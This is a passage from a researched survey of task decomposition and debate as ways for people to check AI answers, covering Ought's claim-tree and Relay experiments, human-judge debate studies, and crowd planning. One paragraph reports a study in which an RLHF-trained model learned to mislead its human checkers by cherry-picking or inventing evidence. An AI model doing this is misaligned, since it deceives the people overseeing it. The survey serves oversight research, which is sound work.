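Ought studied the errors using the 25th percentile and the 50% threshold. It counted nine false claims that the judges approved and twelve true ones that they rejected, though the accuracy it reports for this setting implies 20 errors in total, not 21.

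One false claim, slightly simplified, was that "the film features a group of high-school activists". The expert supported it with two quotations, "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". A judge who sees only these quotations will probably picture teenagers. Ebert meant immature people in their twenties, and his review includes several hints of this, such as a mention that one of the group has graduated from college.

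Ought described the general pattern with conditional probabilities. Write *S* for the false claim, *q* for the short quotation and *t* for the whole review. Then

P(*S* | *q*) > 0.6, but P(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1.

The claim seems likely from the quotation alone but very unlikely given the rest of the review. The second expert had to supply the missing context, but could only rebut with quotations of at most 200 characters. In some cases 300 characters would have been enough. In others the relevant context was scattered through a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, and no excerpt of reasonable length would have been enough.

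If rebuttals could also be claims, the second expert could have written that the activists are adults and supported this with several quotations, each in its own node. Ought proposed this change but had not tested it.

Another false claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. According to the subclaims, the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. Judges accepted the conclusion, although no subclaim connected the excitement to the politics. The second expert could not quote a sentence to prove that the connection was missing. Judges overlooked missing evidence of this kind in eight of the nine trees they wrongly approved.

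Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed to eight of the twelve rejections of true claims. In six of the twelve, the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. For example, a paragraph in one review describes how a decent woman called Ruth puts up with a racist at work, a driver who spews smoke and a stranger who spoils the plot of her book. The paragraph as a whole makes the film sound good, but no single sentence gives much evidence of its quality. Ought expected larger trees to work better in such cases.

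### How errors add up

Larger trees also give a true claim more chances to fail. Suppose judges pass a sound step with probability 0.9, independently of the other steps. A true claim with 4.2 sound steps then passes with probability

0.9^4.2 ≈ 0.64.

The rule rejects more than a third of true claims even though judges correctly accept nine in ten sound steps. The actual recall was 0.42, which is what you would get if each sound step passed about 81% of the time.

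The rule's benefit is that adding steps also makes false claims fail more often. Suppose a false claim has one bad step, which judges wrongly pass with probability 0.3, and 3.2 sound steps, each of which they pass with probability 0.9. The claim is approved with probability 0.3 × 0.9^3.2 ≈ 0.21. If half of all claims are true, about three quarters of the approved claims will be true.

Ought hoped that depth-5 trees would eventually handle a much wider range of claims, perhaps including claims about whole collections of books. If every claim had 3.2 subclaims, as in the film-review trees, a depth-5 tree would have about 152 steps. If judges passed 90% of sound steps, a true claim would pass about once in nine million attempts. To bring the pass rate for true claims back to 64%, judges would have to pass 99.7% of sound steps.

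Asking more people about each step can lower the error rate only if their mistakes are independent. Every judge of the activists claim saw the same two misleading quotations and the same inadequate rebuttal, so a hundred judges might well have made the same mistake as four. Preventing this kind of error requires giving the judges better evidence.

### What Ought thought was wrong with the experiment

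Ought published a long list of flaws with the results, several of which could have made the method look better than it is. Ought fitted the scoring rule afterwards and let experts choose claims that suited small trees. The experts were its own employees and knew what the experiment was for. The claims were also close to the text, so the results may not apply to claims that need longer inferences. Untrained experts may also be worse at defending false claims than true ones, which would make the judges' task easier than against a skilled liar.

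Contamination was also a risk, because the pool of participants was small and many people judged several steps of the same tree. Ought tried to schedule people on different trees, asked whether they had recognised anything, and excluded their judgments if they had. Nobody saw both the depth-1 and depth-2 versions of a tree.

Other flaws probably made the method's results worse. The wide disagreement suggested that participants didn't fully understand the task, and Ought proposed trying something simpler first, such as arguments about arithmetic. Rebuttals could only be quotations. The instructions also changed a little during the experiment, and some steps received more judgments than others, though it is hard to say whether either would have helped or hurt the results.

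### Debates with limited reading

A separate line of research kept the long texts but gave the whole dispute to one judge. These studies test whether a person who hasn't read the text can use arguments and quotations to find the right answer. Every evaluation tree depends on this ability, but the studies don't test whether a group can divide up the judging.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 hired writers argued for a correct or an incorrect answer to questions about 5,000-word stories. Each argument had up to 500 characters and came with one to three quotations. Then 194 crowd workers chose between two answers, with 90 seconds to look at the story and whatever help their condition provided.

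On the questions with the most tempting wrong answers (about half of them), workers with only the story were right 68.0% of the time. Accuracy rose to 73.3% with quotations for both answers, but adding arguments to the quotations brought no further improvement (71.7%). Time pressure doesn't seem to explain this, since pilot limits between 60 and 120 seconds made almost no difference, but nearly a quarter of the workers surveyed said they mistrusted the arguments and ignored them.

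The two writers in that study never answered each other, and the lack of replies was an obvious explanation for the result. In the two-turn study, Parrish and colleagues added counter-arguments, selected the better half of 32 judges, and allowed up to five minutes per judgment. Judges who read the counter-arguments chose correctly 72.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for judges who saw only the quotations. When the payment scheme strongly encouraged judges to abstain if unsure, the figures were 64.7% and 66.7%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

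The first clearly positive result came a year later, when Michael and colleagues hid the story completely and let the debate continue until the judge chose to stop. Most of their 19 participants were university debaters. Each turn allowed 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be verified quotations, and judges could put questions to both sides. Judges were right in 84% of debates, compared with 74% of cases in consultancy, where a single expert argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. The debates revealed only 3.5% of the story on average.

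These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues found that arguments don't improve on quotations from both sides. Michael and colleagues tested whether judges do better with two opposed experts than with one who may be lying. Their study had no condition in which judges saw both sides' quotations without the arguments, so the quotations could account for much of the advantage of having two experts. They also introduced the single-expert condition, called consultancy, partway through the project, and the difference was only just significant (p = 0.04).

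The error analysis does support having an opponent. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest expert. In a debate, the opponent can supply that evidence, though in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest side had failed to use important evidence well. A quarter of those debates ended after one round, before anyone could answer a lie.

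Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied a setting in which nobody argues the other side. They trained a model against a stand-in for human approval and gave people three minutes to check its answers to QuALITY questions, with the story available. The model hardly became more accurate, but people approved 65% of its wrong answers, up from 41% before the training. Among other things, it had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence. Verified quotations would have stopped it from inventing evidence but not from cherry-picking.

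### Human judges in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use hidden stories, but language models often do the judging. For example, *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) uses the QuALITY stories and has one model judge a debate between two others. Several recent studies with human judges use short factual claims instead, so there is no text to hide.

Results from debate experiments are mixed. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that people judged claims about COVID-19 correctly 70.1% of the time after a debate and 60.0% after a consultancy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that debates on unfamiliar scientific topics raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not help.

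*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports less encouraging results. Its participants knew that an AI model was right most of the time, so unlike judges in the album-review game and the hidden-story debates, they had a reason to favour one side from the start. Neither of two simple aids improved their judgments overall, but arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong.

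*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, October 2026) is the recent study most similar to the hidden-story debates. Each of its 369 judges read one debate between two AI models about a detective story, then decided which of two suspects was guilty without having read the story. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as needless length, professional jargon or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

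Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. If the two groups were about equal in size, overall accuracy was around 52%, barely better than guessing. Speaking order may not explain the difference, because there were only four stories and each kept the same order throughout. Two easier stories could have produced the same gap. The researchers also made the task hard by choosing the innocent suspect whom earlier readers had most often thought guilty.

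People who mentioned physical evidence when explaining their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This is only a correlation, but it fits Parrish and colleagues' earlier finding that people gain more from the text itself than from arguments about it.

Lawyers judge much longer texts under time pressure as part of their work. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students checked debt-collection files of about 55 pages against seven legal requirements, with ten minutes for each file. In half of the reviews, an AI assistant recommended a verdict on every part of a requirement and cited quotations that software had located in the file. With the assistant, average accuracy per requirement was 5.3 percentage points higher, and reviews took about a quarter less time.

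The gains depended on where the evidence was:

| Requirement | What makes it difficult | Right without assistant | Right with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit | Facts on several pages | 78% | 88% |
| Balance of the debt | Facts on several pages | 86% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | Facts on several pages | 85% | 92% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | Additional reasoning | 88% | 93% |
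| Agreement to the debt | Little, since the evidence is in one place | 95% | 98% |

Only the first three improvements in accuracy were statistically significant. They involved scattered facts that are quick to check once found, which favours splitting up a long text. But the design can't separate the effect of the quotations from that of the recommendations. On the date of last payment, the assistant alone was right 87% of the time, so students who accepted all its recommendations would have done almost as well as the assisted group.

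Worledge and colleagues also used a weakest-step rule, because by law a file that fails one part of a requirement fails the whole requirement. Errors added up much as they do in a claim tree. Without the assistant, students were right at least 85% of the time on six of the seven requirements. But when the researchers combined the requirements whose failure calls for an amended complaint, the students passed only 69% of the files that were in order. With the assistant, they passed 82%.

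## Mathematics and programming problems

An experimenter can score a puzzle with a numerical solution with certainty, which isn't always possible when the question is whether a critic liked a film, because readers may disagree. Every puzzle on Project Euler, the website that Ought used for its Relay experiment, has one number as its answer, and the site checks it automatically. According to *Project Euler*, a programmer's published set of solutions, each puzzle also has an efficient solution that a modest computer can run in under a minute, so running a good program uses little of a ten-minute turn.

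The drawback of automatic checking is that a rejected answer gives no hint of how close it was or which step went wrong.

### Problems that need a new concept

People can split a multiplication using a rule they learned at school. However long the numbers are, each piece is a smaller multiplication or an addition, and the person who receives the whole problem knows this before she starts. In a talk published as Ought (2018), Ought's founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, contrasted this with a problem from halfway through a mathematics textbook. A reader who gets that far has built up concepts and rules of thumb by solving many simpler problems. If nobody may spend more than 15 minutes on the task, nobody in the group has time to build up this background.

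A typical exercise from the middle of an algebra textbook is to prove that every group with a prime number of elements is cyclic. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into a third and obeys a few rules. For example, the hours on a clock face form a group under addition. A group is cyclic if you can reach every element by repeatedly combining one element with itself.

The usual proof starts with any element except the identity, which changes nothing when combined with another element. The elements you can reach from the chosen one form a group inside the original group. An earlier theorem in the book shows that the size of the inner group must divide the size of the outer one. A prime number is divisible only by 1 and itself, and the inner group has at least two elements, so it must be the whole group.

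A stranger could check most of these steps. Answering "A whole number divides 7 and is greater than 1. What is it?" requires no algebra. The hard part is thinking of the inner group and remembering that the theorem applies to it. Students learn to do this by working through exercises.

Stuhlmüller proposed replacing this gradual learning with an explicit record. The group would translate the relevant parts of the textbook into nested meanings built from pointers. Participants could expand the word "cyclic" into a statement about elements and combinations, then expand each of those terms further. They could then ask whether one fully spelled-out proposition implies another, even if none of them had studied the subject. Stuhlmüller said it wasn't entirely clear to him how to do this.

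He also acknowledged that his method resembled "Good Old-Fashioned AI", the older approach of writing knowledge down as explicit symbols and rules, which had failed. He hoped to succeed because his method could use a vast number of steps. Machine learning would eventually imitate the result of a huge tree, so nobody would have to work through all of it.

In the same talk, Stuhlmüller suggested working out the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of all possible pairs of its sub-phrases. If a sub-phrase is any run of consecutive words, a 20-word sentence has 210 sub-phrases and 21,945 pairs. People in an experiment would have to work through all of these pairs, which would take more than 360 hours at one minute per pair.

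Even with a perfect translation, the group would still have to find the theorem it needs. Suppose the first half of the book contains 200 theorems, and one person takes ten minutes to decide whether a theorem helps. Checking all of them takes about 33 hours. If the proof depends on combining two theorems, checking all 19,900 pairs at the same rate takes over 3,300 hours. A student who has done the exercises might think of the right pair within minutes.

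Besides textbook exercises, Stuhlmüller wanted to try difficult mathematics and programming puzzles. People sometimes give up on such a puzzle, then suddenly know the solution in the shower the next day. An experiment could test whether a group can solve one when no member works on it for more than 15 minutes.

Puzzles can depend on earlier learning too. Project Euler describes many people's experience of its problems as "inductive chain learning", in which one problem introduces a concept that makes a previously inaccessible problem possible. Whether a group solves one of these puzzles may therefore depend on whether any member already knew the crucial concept.

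### A programming relay

In 2017 the programmer Buck Shlegeris, who had been reading Christiano's posts about amplification, suggested turning the idea into a game called relay programming. The first player receives a difficult problem by email and has ten minutes to write the email that the second player will receive. New players continue in this way until somebody solves the problem.

Shlegeris expected players to keep a list of tasks at the top of the email. An early player who sees three approaches might add three tasks, each to investigate one approach and summarise how promising it is. The player would then add a fourth task, to read the summaries and pursue the best approach. If that approach fails, another player writes down why and returns to the summaries. Players could also spend their turns condensing what others had written.

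Shlegeris's example was a Project Euler problem about cubes. The digits of 41063625, which is 345 cubed, can be rearranged to make two other cubes, 56623104 and 66430125. The task is to find the smallest cube for which exactly five arrangements of the digits are cubes. He didn't know how to solve it and doubted that he would get far in ten minutes, but was 75% confident that he could solve it in five hours.

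The problem becomes much easier if a player thinks of sorting the digits of each cube. The three cubes all give 01234566 when sorted this way, so a short program can sort the digits of every cube and look for five that give the same result. A player who thinks of this could finish within one turn. Until someone does, pages of notes about other approaches may hardly help.

Shlegeris thought some kinds of programming would suit the format. He guessed that building the visible part of an app would take less than twice as long in ten-minute pieces, because the steps come in an obvious order. He doubted that any number of copies of himself could translate a complicated English sentence into idiomatic French this way, though he said the task would also take him a long time without the time limit.

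Before anyone had played, one AI researcher predicted that a relay on the cubes problem would take more than 50 times as long as one person. Shlegeris estimated that one person would need five hours, so the relay would take over 250 hours, or 1,500 turns. The researcher was more hopeful about a 45-minute problem, but thought that the fifth player might just read the question and solve it without using the first four players' work.

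### Forty puzzles in ten-minute turns

Ben Goldhaber built the Relay software and ran the experiment for Ought from September to November 2018. He chose puzzles that would take one of the players about 20 to 90 minutes alone, much easier than Shlegeris had expected the cubes problem to be. Ought's account from December 2018 differs slightly from the later write-up by Goldhaber and Owain Evans, who advised on the project:

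| | Ought, December 2018 | Goldhaber and Evans, later |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98 signed up | 103 volunteered |
| Total working time | About 47 hours, in 281 turns | 48 hours |
| Puzzles started | 40 | 40 |
| Longer chains | 25 puzzles with at least five turns | 25 puzzles with more than five people |
| Puzzles solved | 4 | 4 |

Neither account explains the differences, which are too small to affect the conclusions. How the players divided their time matters more. On average, each puzzle received seven turns, or 70 minutes of work. One person working alone might need that long, so the players had little time left for reading notes and handing over. If working in relay only doubles the time required, a 45-minute puzzle needs nine turns.

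Ought counted four turns or fewer on 15 of the 40 puzzles, which means at most 40 minutes each. Many of these chains stopped early, so the 10% success rate is a poor estimate of what the players could have solved if they had kept going.

### Prize Strings

The players solved *Prize Strings* in three turns, and each built quickly on what the others had done. In the puzzle, a school gives a prize for good attendance. A child's record marks each day as on time (O), absent (A) or late (L). A child loses the prize by being absent three days in a row or late more than once. The task is to count the possible 30-day records that win the prize.

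There are 3^30 possible records, or about 206 trillion, so checking them one by one would take far too long. But whether a child can still win depends on only two facts about the past, namely how many days in a row the child has just been absent and whether the child has ever been late. *Problem 191*, a published solution, uses this to count records without listing them. For the first four days, the counts are:

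| Day | Never late: 0, 1 or 2 absences at the end | Late once: 0, 1 or 2 absences at the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 2, 1, 1 | 3, 1, 0 | 8 |
| 3 | 4, 2, 1 | 8, 3, 1 | 19 |
| 4 | 7, 4, 2 | 19, 8, 3 | 43 |

You can calculate each row from the one above. On day 4, for example, the number of records that have no lateness and don't end in an absence is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, because being on time ends any run of absences. Someone who had the rules for the six numbers could fill in the next row without knowing about the school.

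The puzzle also gives the correct answer for four days, 43, so any player can test the program on this small case before trusting the code. This makes another player's mistake fairly easy to detect, though not necessarily easy to locate in the code.

One person can take much longer than three turns. In *Project Euler problem 191, or, how I learned to stop counting*, Somers (2011) reports spending seven to ten hours on the puzzle, although he had tackled more than 140 others on the site. He began by counting the records that lose. His first attempt found 13 for the four-day case instead of 38, so he knew at once that he had missed some. He then lost about two hours because the puzzle reminded him of an earlier one whose method didn't fit. Eventually he thought of counting day by day, which led him to the solution.

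Somers estimated that people with plenty of practice on similar puzzles could probably finish in under an hour, and that others should expect to spend an afternoon or two. The three Relay turns took at most half an hour in total. The group took less than a tenth as long as Somers, but up to one and a half times as long as a player who could solve the puzzle alone in 20 minutes. The second comparison is more relevant to decomposition, because the first mostly reflects what the players already knew. We can't calculate the overhead without solo times from the same players.

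### A Scoop of Blancmange

*A Scoop of Blancmange* asks for the area enclosed by a circle and a jagged curve. The height of the curve at a point *x* is

*y* = *s*(*x*) + *s*(2*x*)/2 + *s*(4*x*)/4 + …,

where *s* is the distance to the nearest whole number. At *x* = 1/4, for example, the first two terms are each 1/4 and all the others are zero, so the height is 1/2. The curve has corners at every scale, which makes its shape awkward to handle with ordinary formulas.

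*Problem 226*, a published solution, finds where the curve crosses the circle and then adds up the areas of tens of thousands of vertical strips. Strips 0.00001 wide gave the correct answer, while wider ones led to errors. The Relay players made 13 attempts, and their best answer was off by one in the last of the eight decimal places the site requires.

They officially failed, but they had clearly understood the geometry and written a program that nearly worked. A score that allowed for small errors would have raised the number of solved puzzles from four to five. An almost correct area is much better evidence for decomposition than no answer, but automatic checking counts both as failures. Experimenters could decide before the experiment how close an answer must be to count as a partial success.

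The remaining work might have worked well as a single turn. A player who didn't understand why anyone wanted the area could still halve the width of the strips, run the program again and report whether the eighth decimal place changed.

### Pandigital Step Numbers

The longest chain had 41 players, who together spent almost seven hours on *Pandigital Step Numbers*. Project Euler's *Step Numbers* defines a step number as one in which neighbouring digits always differ by one, such as 45656. A pandigital number contains every digit from 0 to 9. The puzzle is to count the numbers below 10^40 that have both properties.

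The method is similar to the one for *Prize Strings*. To extend a partial number, you only need to know its last digit and which digits have already appeared. *Problem 178*, a published solution, uses a "mask", a row of ten yes-or-no entries, to record which digits have appeared. Someone who learned to count this way on one puzzle would have a large advantage on the other, which is the kind of learning that Project Euler describes.

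The Relay players made substantial progress, but one line of their program set the entry for a number's first digit to "no" when it should have been "yes". The mistake was still there when the program reached the last player. Goldhaber and Evans thought it had probably contributed to the failure, and that it was hard to find in ten minutes because of the problem's size.

The mistake affects only numbers that start with 9 and never return to it. A number that starts with 5 and contains all ten digits must visit digits on both sides of 5. Because it moves one step at a time, it has to pass through 5 again on the way, and the program records the 5 then. The same holds for any first digit from 1 to 8. If the rest of the program was correct, it would have produced a large, plausible number that was somewhat too small.

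A test on ten-digit numbers would have exposed the mistake. Only one of them, 9876543210, has both properties, since 0123456789 starts with a zero. A program that fails to record the initial 9 finds none. Unlike *Prize Strings*, this puzzle doesn't include the answer to a smaller case, so a player would have had to think of the test, work out its answer by hand, and still have time to run it.

In a chain like this, everyone inherits the same program, so even 41 players give little protection against a mistake that none of them looks for. Ought listed tests for parts of a problem as one of the three strategies that seemed most helpful in Relay. It also noted that players who don't know each other can't be sure that earlier turns were free of bugs.

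### Reading other people's notes

One player later recalled sometimes opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried, with no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the problem and the notes took the full ten minutes, which left no time to rephrase them for the next person.

The same player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear next step. One puzzle about prime numbers needed a fast way to check whether a number is prime. Writing that check fitted easily into ten minutes and didn't require understanding the full puzzle. The check was also easy to test, since it should accept 97 and reject 91, which is 7 times 13. Finding a bug was usually harder to hand over, because it often required understanding both the puzzle and the code.

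To cope, players in the early rounds began to label their notes with square brackets or cross out old ones so that others could decide what to skip. On another puzzle about primes, several players spent their turns tidying a messy document and writing down next steps. Ought found that it helped to spend part of a turn preparing for the next person and to mark which tasks were ready and which needed more detail. People tended to need several turns to get used to this because they were naturally tempted to make as much progress as possible on the puzzle itself.

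According to a second-hand account from another participant, people kept repeating each other's work until somebody, usually the same person, ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle in a single turn. This can't explain every success, because the players on *Prize Strings* did build on one another's work. But if some of the other successes happened this way, they are evidence about one person's skill and provide little evidence about dividing up a problem.

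### Why most of the puzzles remained unsolved

Relay's failures have at least six possible explanations, and several probably applied at once.

| Explanation | Evidence from Relay | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Some players lacked the skill | Not everyone could have solved these puzzles alone | Test players alone on similar puzzles, then compare relays of those who pass with relays of those who don't |
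| Players were new to the format | The average player had about three turns | Compare a team's early relays with its later ones on equally hard puzzles |
| Players were spread over too many puzzles | The average puzzle received 70 minutes | Run every chain for the same large number of turns |
| The software got in the way | Shared documents became long and messy | Have people work alone, some in Relay's software and some with their usual tools |
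| Ten minutes was too short | Reading sometimes took the whole turn | Vary the length of a turn but keep the total time the same |
| The puzzles didn't suit the format | Some needed one key idea or hid a small bug | Compare kinds of puzzle that take people equally long alone |

Even if an experimenter dealt with all six, a gap between relays and solo work could still have different causes. Comparing four ways of working on the same puzzles would help to find them:

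- one person works without interruption
- one person works in ten-minute turns a week apart, with only the notes and code as a reminder
- a different person takes each turn, as in Relay
- each person works alone for ten minutes and sees nobody else's notes.

The experiment would have to assign people at random, because a puzzle is easier the second time someone solves it. If the person with weekly turns does much worse than the one who works straight through, interruptions explain much of the difficulty. If a relay of strangers does worse still, the further drop is more likely due to differences in skill or trouble understanding other people's work. The player who described the ten-page document said that Relay felt much like returning to one's own project after a break, so interruptions alone may do considerable harm.

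The people who work separately for ten minutes show how often somebody simply sees the trick. If each new player has a 5% chance of solving a puzzle within one turn without help, the chance that at least one of 14 players solves it is 51% (1 − 0.95^14 ≈ 0.51). A relay of 14 turns would have to succeed more often than that before we could conclude that the notes helped.

Relay had none of these comparisons, and Goldhaber and Evans declined to conclude that working in relay is inherently inefficient. They thought players might improve as they developed strategies for splitting up problems and coordinating their work. Players had about three turns each, so most had little chance to learn how to write for the next person.

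The unsolved puzzles also have no finishing times to compare with solo work. When the relay on *Pandigital Step Numbers* stopped, it had already taken more than four and a half times the 90 minutes that a solo solver might need. The next player might have found the bug and finished, or another 41 players might have missed it. Ought started running Relay with small teams to address the problems of skill, experience and trust, but later decided not to continue the project.

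## Fact-finding and the evaluation of plans

A Relay player could write and test a check for prime numbers without understanding the puzzle it belonged to. Fact-finding often works similarly. If a claim rests on four dates, four strangers can look them up and four others can check them, and none of them has to know the claim. The parts of a plan are harder to judge separately, because they compete for the same money and time. A plan's merit also depends on what the person who asked for it wants, which nobody can look up.

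### Where errors enter a fact check

Ought's fact-checking task has the form "Is it true that [proposition]?" Take the proposition that Albert Einstein was older than Marie Curie when each of them first won a Nobel Prize. The person at the top needs four facts, namely two years of birth and the years of two prizes. Einstein's are 1879 and 1921, and Curie's are 1867 and 1903. He was therefore about 42 and she was about 36, so the proposition is true. A group can reach the wrong verdict in several ways:

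| Mistake | What happens | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Missing a step | The top person asks only who was born first, and learns that Curie was | False |
| Answering a slightly different question | Somebody gives 1911, the year of Curie's second prize, which makes her 44 | False |
| Confusing similar names | A sub-question says only "Curie", and somebody looks up her husband Pierre, who was 44 in 1903 | False |
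| Combining the answers wrongly | The top person subtracts each birth year from the other person's prize year, which makes Einstein 24 and Curie 54 | False |

None of these mistakes involves a false date. Curie did win a Nobel Prize in 1911, so a checker who reads only "Did Marie Curie win a Nobel Prize in 1911?" will approve the answer. To catch the mistake, the checker has to compare the answer with the sub-question exactly as the top person wrote it, including the word "first". If the top person left that word out, checking the answers won't catch the mistake.

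### How often people make these mistakes

In *Multi-Hop Question Answering* (October 2025), Su, Cardie and Healey measured how well people manage each of these steps. They recruited 40 fluent English speakers through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants, and excluded one whose answers didn't make sense. They took the questions from a Wikipedia-based collection designed so that each question needs facts from more than one document. Everyone did the same five tasks in the same order, with about six questions in each.

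| Task | What participants had to work with | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a multi-step question | The question and paragraphs containing the facts | 80.2% | 97 seconds |
| Split a multi-step question | The question | 78.2% | 20 seconds |
| Answer a single-step question | A ready-made sub-question and 10 to 20 paragraphs | 84.1% | 139 seconds |
| Combine answers | The original question, its sub-questions and their answers | 97.3% | 9 seconds |
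| Recognize whether a question needs several facts | The question | 67.9% | 11 seconds |

The most common mistakes in answering questions from the paragraphs were answering a different question, such as "who" instead of "when", and confusing people with similar names. When splitting a question, people most often forgot the last step. For example, they asked for the release dates of two films but not which date was earlier.

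These figures allow a rough prediction of what would happen if different people did each step. Suppose a question needs two facts, every step has to go right, and mistakes are independent. The chance of a correct answer is then

0.782 × 0.841 × 0.841 × 0.973 ≈ 0.54,

compared with 0.80 for one person who answers directly. The estimate is probably too low. Many of the splitting mistakes were harmless, since the person at the top would compare two release dates without being told to. A wrong date can also still lead to the right verdict about which film came first. But even with perfect splitting, the chance is only about 0.69. On questions this small, the group has to do two searches and can fail at either of them, while one person can read everything in about a minute and a half. The paragraphs would have to be much longer before splitting had a chance of paying off.

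That calculation assumes that somebody decides to split the question. Participants recognized questions that needed several facts only 65.3% of the time, even though they had just worked through four tasks on telling these questions from ones that didn't. Guessing would give 50%. The lowest accuracy on any question was 51.3%, which matches 20 of the 39 people answering correctly.

Some of these errors may be disagreements about what counts as a step. One example in the instructions names Paul McCartney and three other musicians and asks when their band began. The instructions classify it as complex because you first have to identify the band, but someone who recognizes the Beatles at once needs only one fact. Tiredness could also have lowered the scores, since this task always came last.

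Failing to recognize that a question needs a second step probably does more harm in a tree than it did in this study. When Su and colleagues asked for a direct answer, participants had all the paragraphs and could come across the missing fact while reading. In a tree, a participant who thinks that one fact is enough may send a single sub-question to somebody who has only one of the two documents. An experimenter could require everyone to write down sub-questions before answering. This would waste nodes on simple questions, but people often misjudge whether a question needs a second step, and they are somewhat better at writing sub-questions.

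### Long answers from small jobs

The Knowledge Accelerator, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the engineering company Bosch presented in 2016, used division of labour to produce much longer answers. Workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, produced articles on open questions such as how to unclog a bathroom drain or what to do about a PlayStation 3 that shows a solid yellow light.

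Neuroscience News' *Crowd Augmented Cognition* describes a process in which some workers found good web pages and others extracted useful passages from them. Workers then grouped the passages by topic using a machine-learning program called Alloy. They named categories and gave examples, Alloy sorted most of the passages, and people handled the rest. Others turned the groups into an article and added pictures or videos. Each job took 5 to 10 minutes and paid $1.

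Each article cost about $100, according to *Big Thinking in Small Pieces* (Spice, 2016). If all of that went on jobs at the usual rate, an article took around a hundred jobs and 8 to 17 hours of paid work. Aniket Kittur, one of the researchers, thought the cost might fall substantially if the system presented its findings as a list. Much of the money may therefore have gone on making separate findings read like one text.

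The researchers tried 11 questions and compared each article with web pages that included the top five Google results. Paid reviewers rated the articles significantly higher on nearly all questions. *Research Project Mixes Humans and Machines for Better Crowdsourcing* (Schaffhauser, 2016) reports that the reviewers also came from Mechanical Turk and that the two exceptions were both about travel, including one about the best day trips from Barcelona. The researchers suspected that travel sites put a lot of effort into their pages. Another possibility is that the best day trip depends on who is travelling, so gathering more facts helps less than it does with a blocked drain. Two questions are too few to tell which explanation is right.

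This is good evidence that many people with small jobs can produce a long, useful answer. It is much weaker evidence that people can split up a question themselves, because the researchers designed the stages in advance and the software organized the material. The experiment also had no solo baseline, so it can't rule out that one person with ten hours and the same web pages might have written something better than both the group's article and Google's top results. The reviewers judged usefulness, so a clear article with a wrong instruction could still have won. To measure accuracy, an experimenter could draw 50 sentences at random from each article and have someone check them against reliable sources.

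Workers on the project also saw more than a strictly isolated participant would, since Kittur described giving them new ways to see context. But too much context could confuse workers, according to *The Knowledge Accelerator* (Banerjee, 2020), a set of student notes on the research.

### Good parts can make a bad plan

Findings sometimes constrain each other too. To solve a mystery, you may have to notice that two witnesses can't both be telling the truth. *CrowdIA* describes a platform that gives each worker a "context slice" of the documents in a case. If the two witnesses' statements are in different slices, neither worker can see the contradiction, and somebody has to compare the statements later.

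Such connections are normal in a plan. Suppose someone has €800 for three nights in Lisbon, and four people who can't see each other's work each arrange one part of the trip.

| Part | Choice | Cost | Why it looks good alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | Outward flight lands at 23:30 | €180 | Cheapest flights available |
| Flat | Central, with keys available until 22:00 | €330 | Excellent reviews |
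| Food | Market lunches and simple dinners | €180 | Good food at a low price |
| Day trip | Hire car along the coast | €150 | The traveller likes beaches |

If four judges each rate one part, all four parts will probably pass. A rule that approves a plan when every part passes would then approve this one, although it costs €840 and the traveller will arrive after the owner of the flat has gone home. The rule is too lenient here because neither fault lies within a single part. In Ought's film-review experiment, a similar rule rejected many true claims because one sceptical judge was enough to reject a whole tree.

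People working on small pieces can still find both faults. One more person can add up the four prices and compare the total with €800, without knowing that the prices are for a holiday. Another can compare the arrival time with the deadline for the keys. But somebody has to think of these comparisons. Four parts form six pairs, which a group could check one by one, while eleven activities form 55 pairs and 165 sets of three, most of which contain no conflict.

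Repairing the plan takes more coordination. Suppose the person responsible for the flat hears that the plan is €40 over budget and that the keys are a problem. She finds a flat outside the centre for €270, with keys available until midnight, which brings the total down to €780. But no trains run to that neighbourhood after the flight lands, and a taxi costs €25, so the plan is over budget again at €805.

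Giving each person a fixed quarter of the budget would prevent overspending, but it would rule out both flats, since each costs more than €200. Of the shares for the other three parts, €90 would go unspent.

Evaluating plans is easier than making them because a group that only evaluates doesn't have to find repairs. It still has to consider possible repairs to judge how serious a fault is. If two plans fail the same check, one that can be fixed with a five-minute phone call to the flat's owner is much better than one that needs different flights.

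### Splitting the plan or showing everyone the whole

Turkomatic, a 2012 system by Anand Kulkarni, Matthew Can and Björn Hartmann, let workers on Mechanical Turk decide how to split a complex task. A worker who found a job too large divided it into smaller jobs, which other workers could divide again, and later workers merged the results. This is close to Ought's trees. The crowds were only partly successful when they planned without supervision, but their work improved substantially when the person who requested it stepped in.

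Mobi, a system for planning day trips, shows every worker the whole current itinerary. Zhang, Law and colleagues argue in *Human Computation Tasks with Global Constraints* that such tasks are poorly suited to being divided up, because a good solution depends on how its parts fit together. The requester describes the trip in ordinary language and can add countable requirements, such as at least two hours in parks. Workers also see a map and everyone's suggestions, and can change anything.

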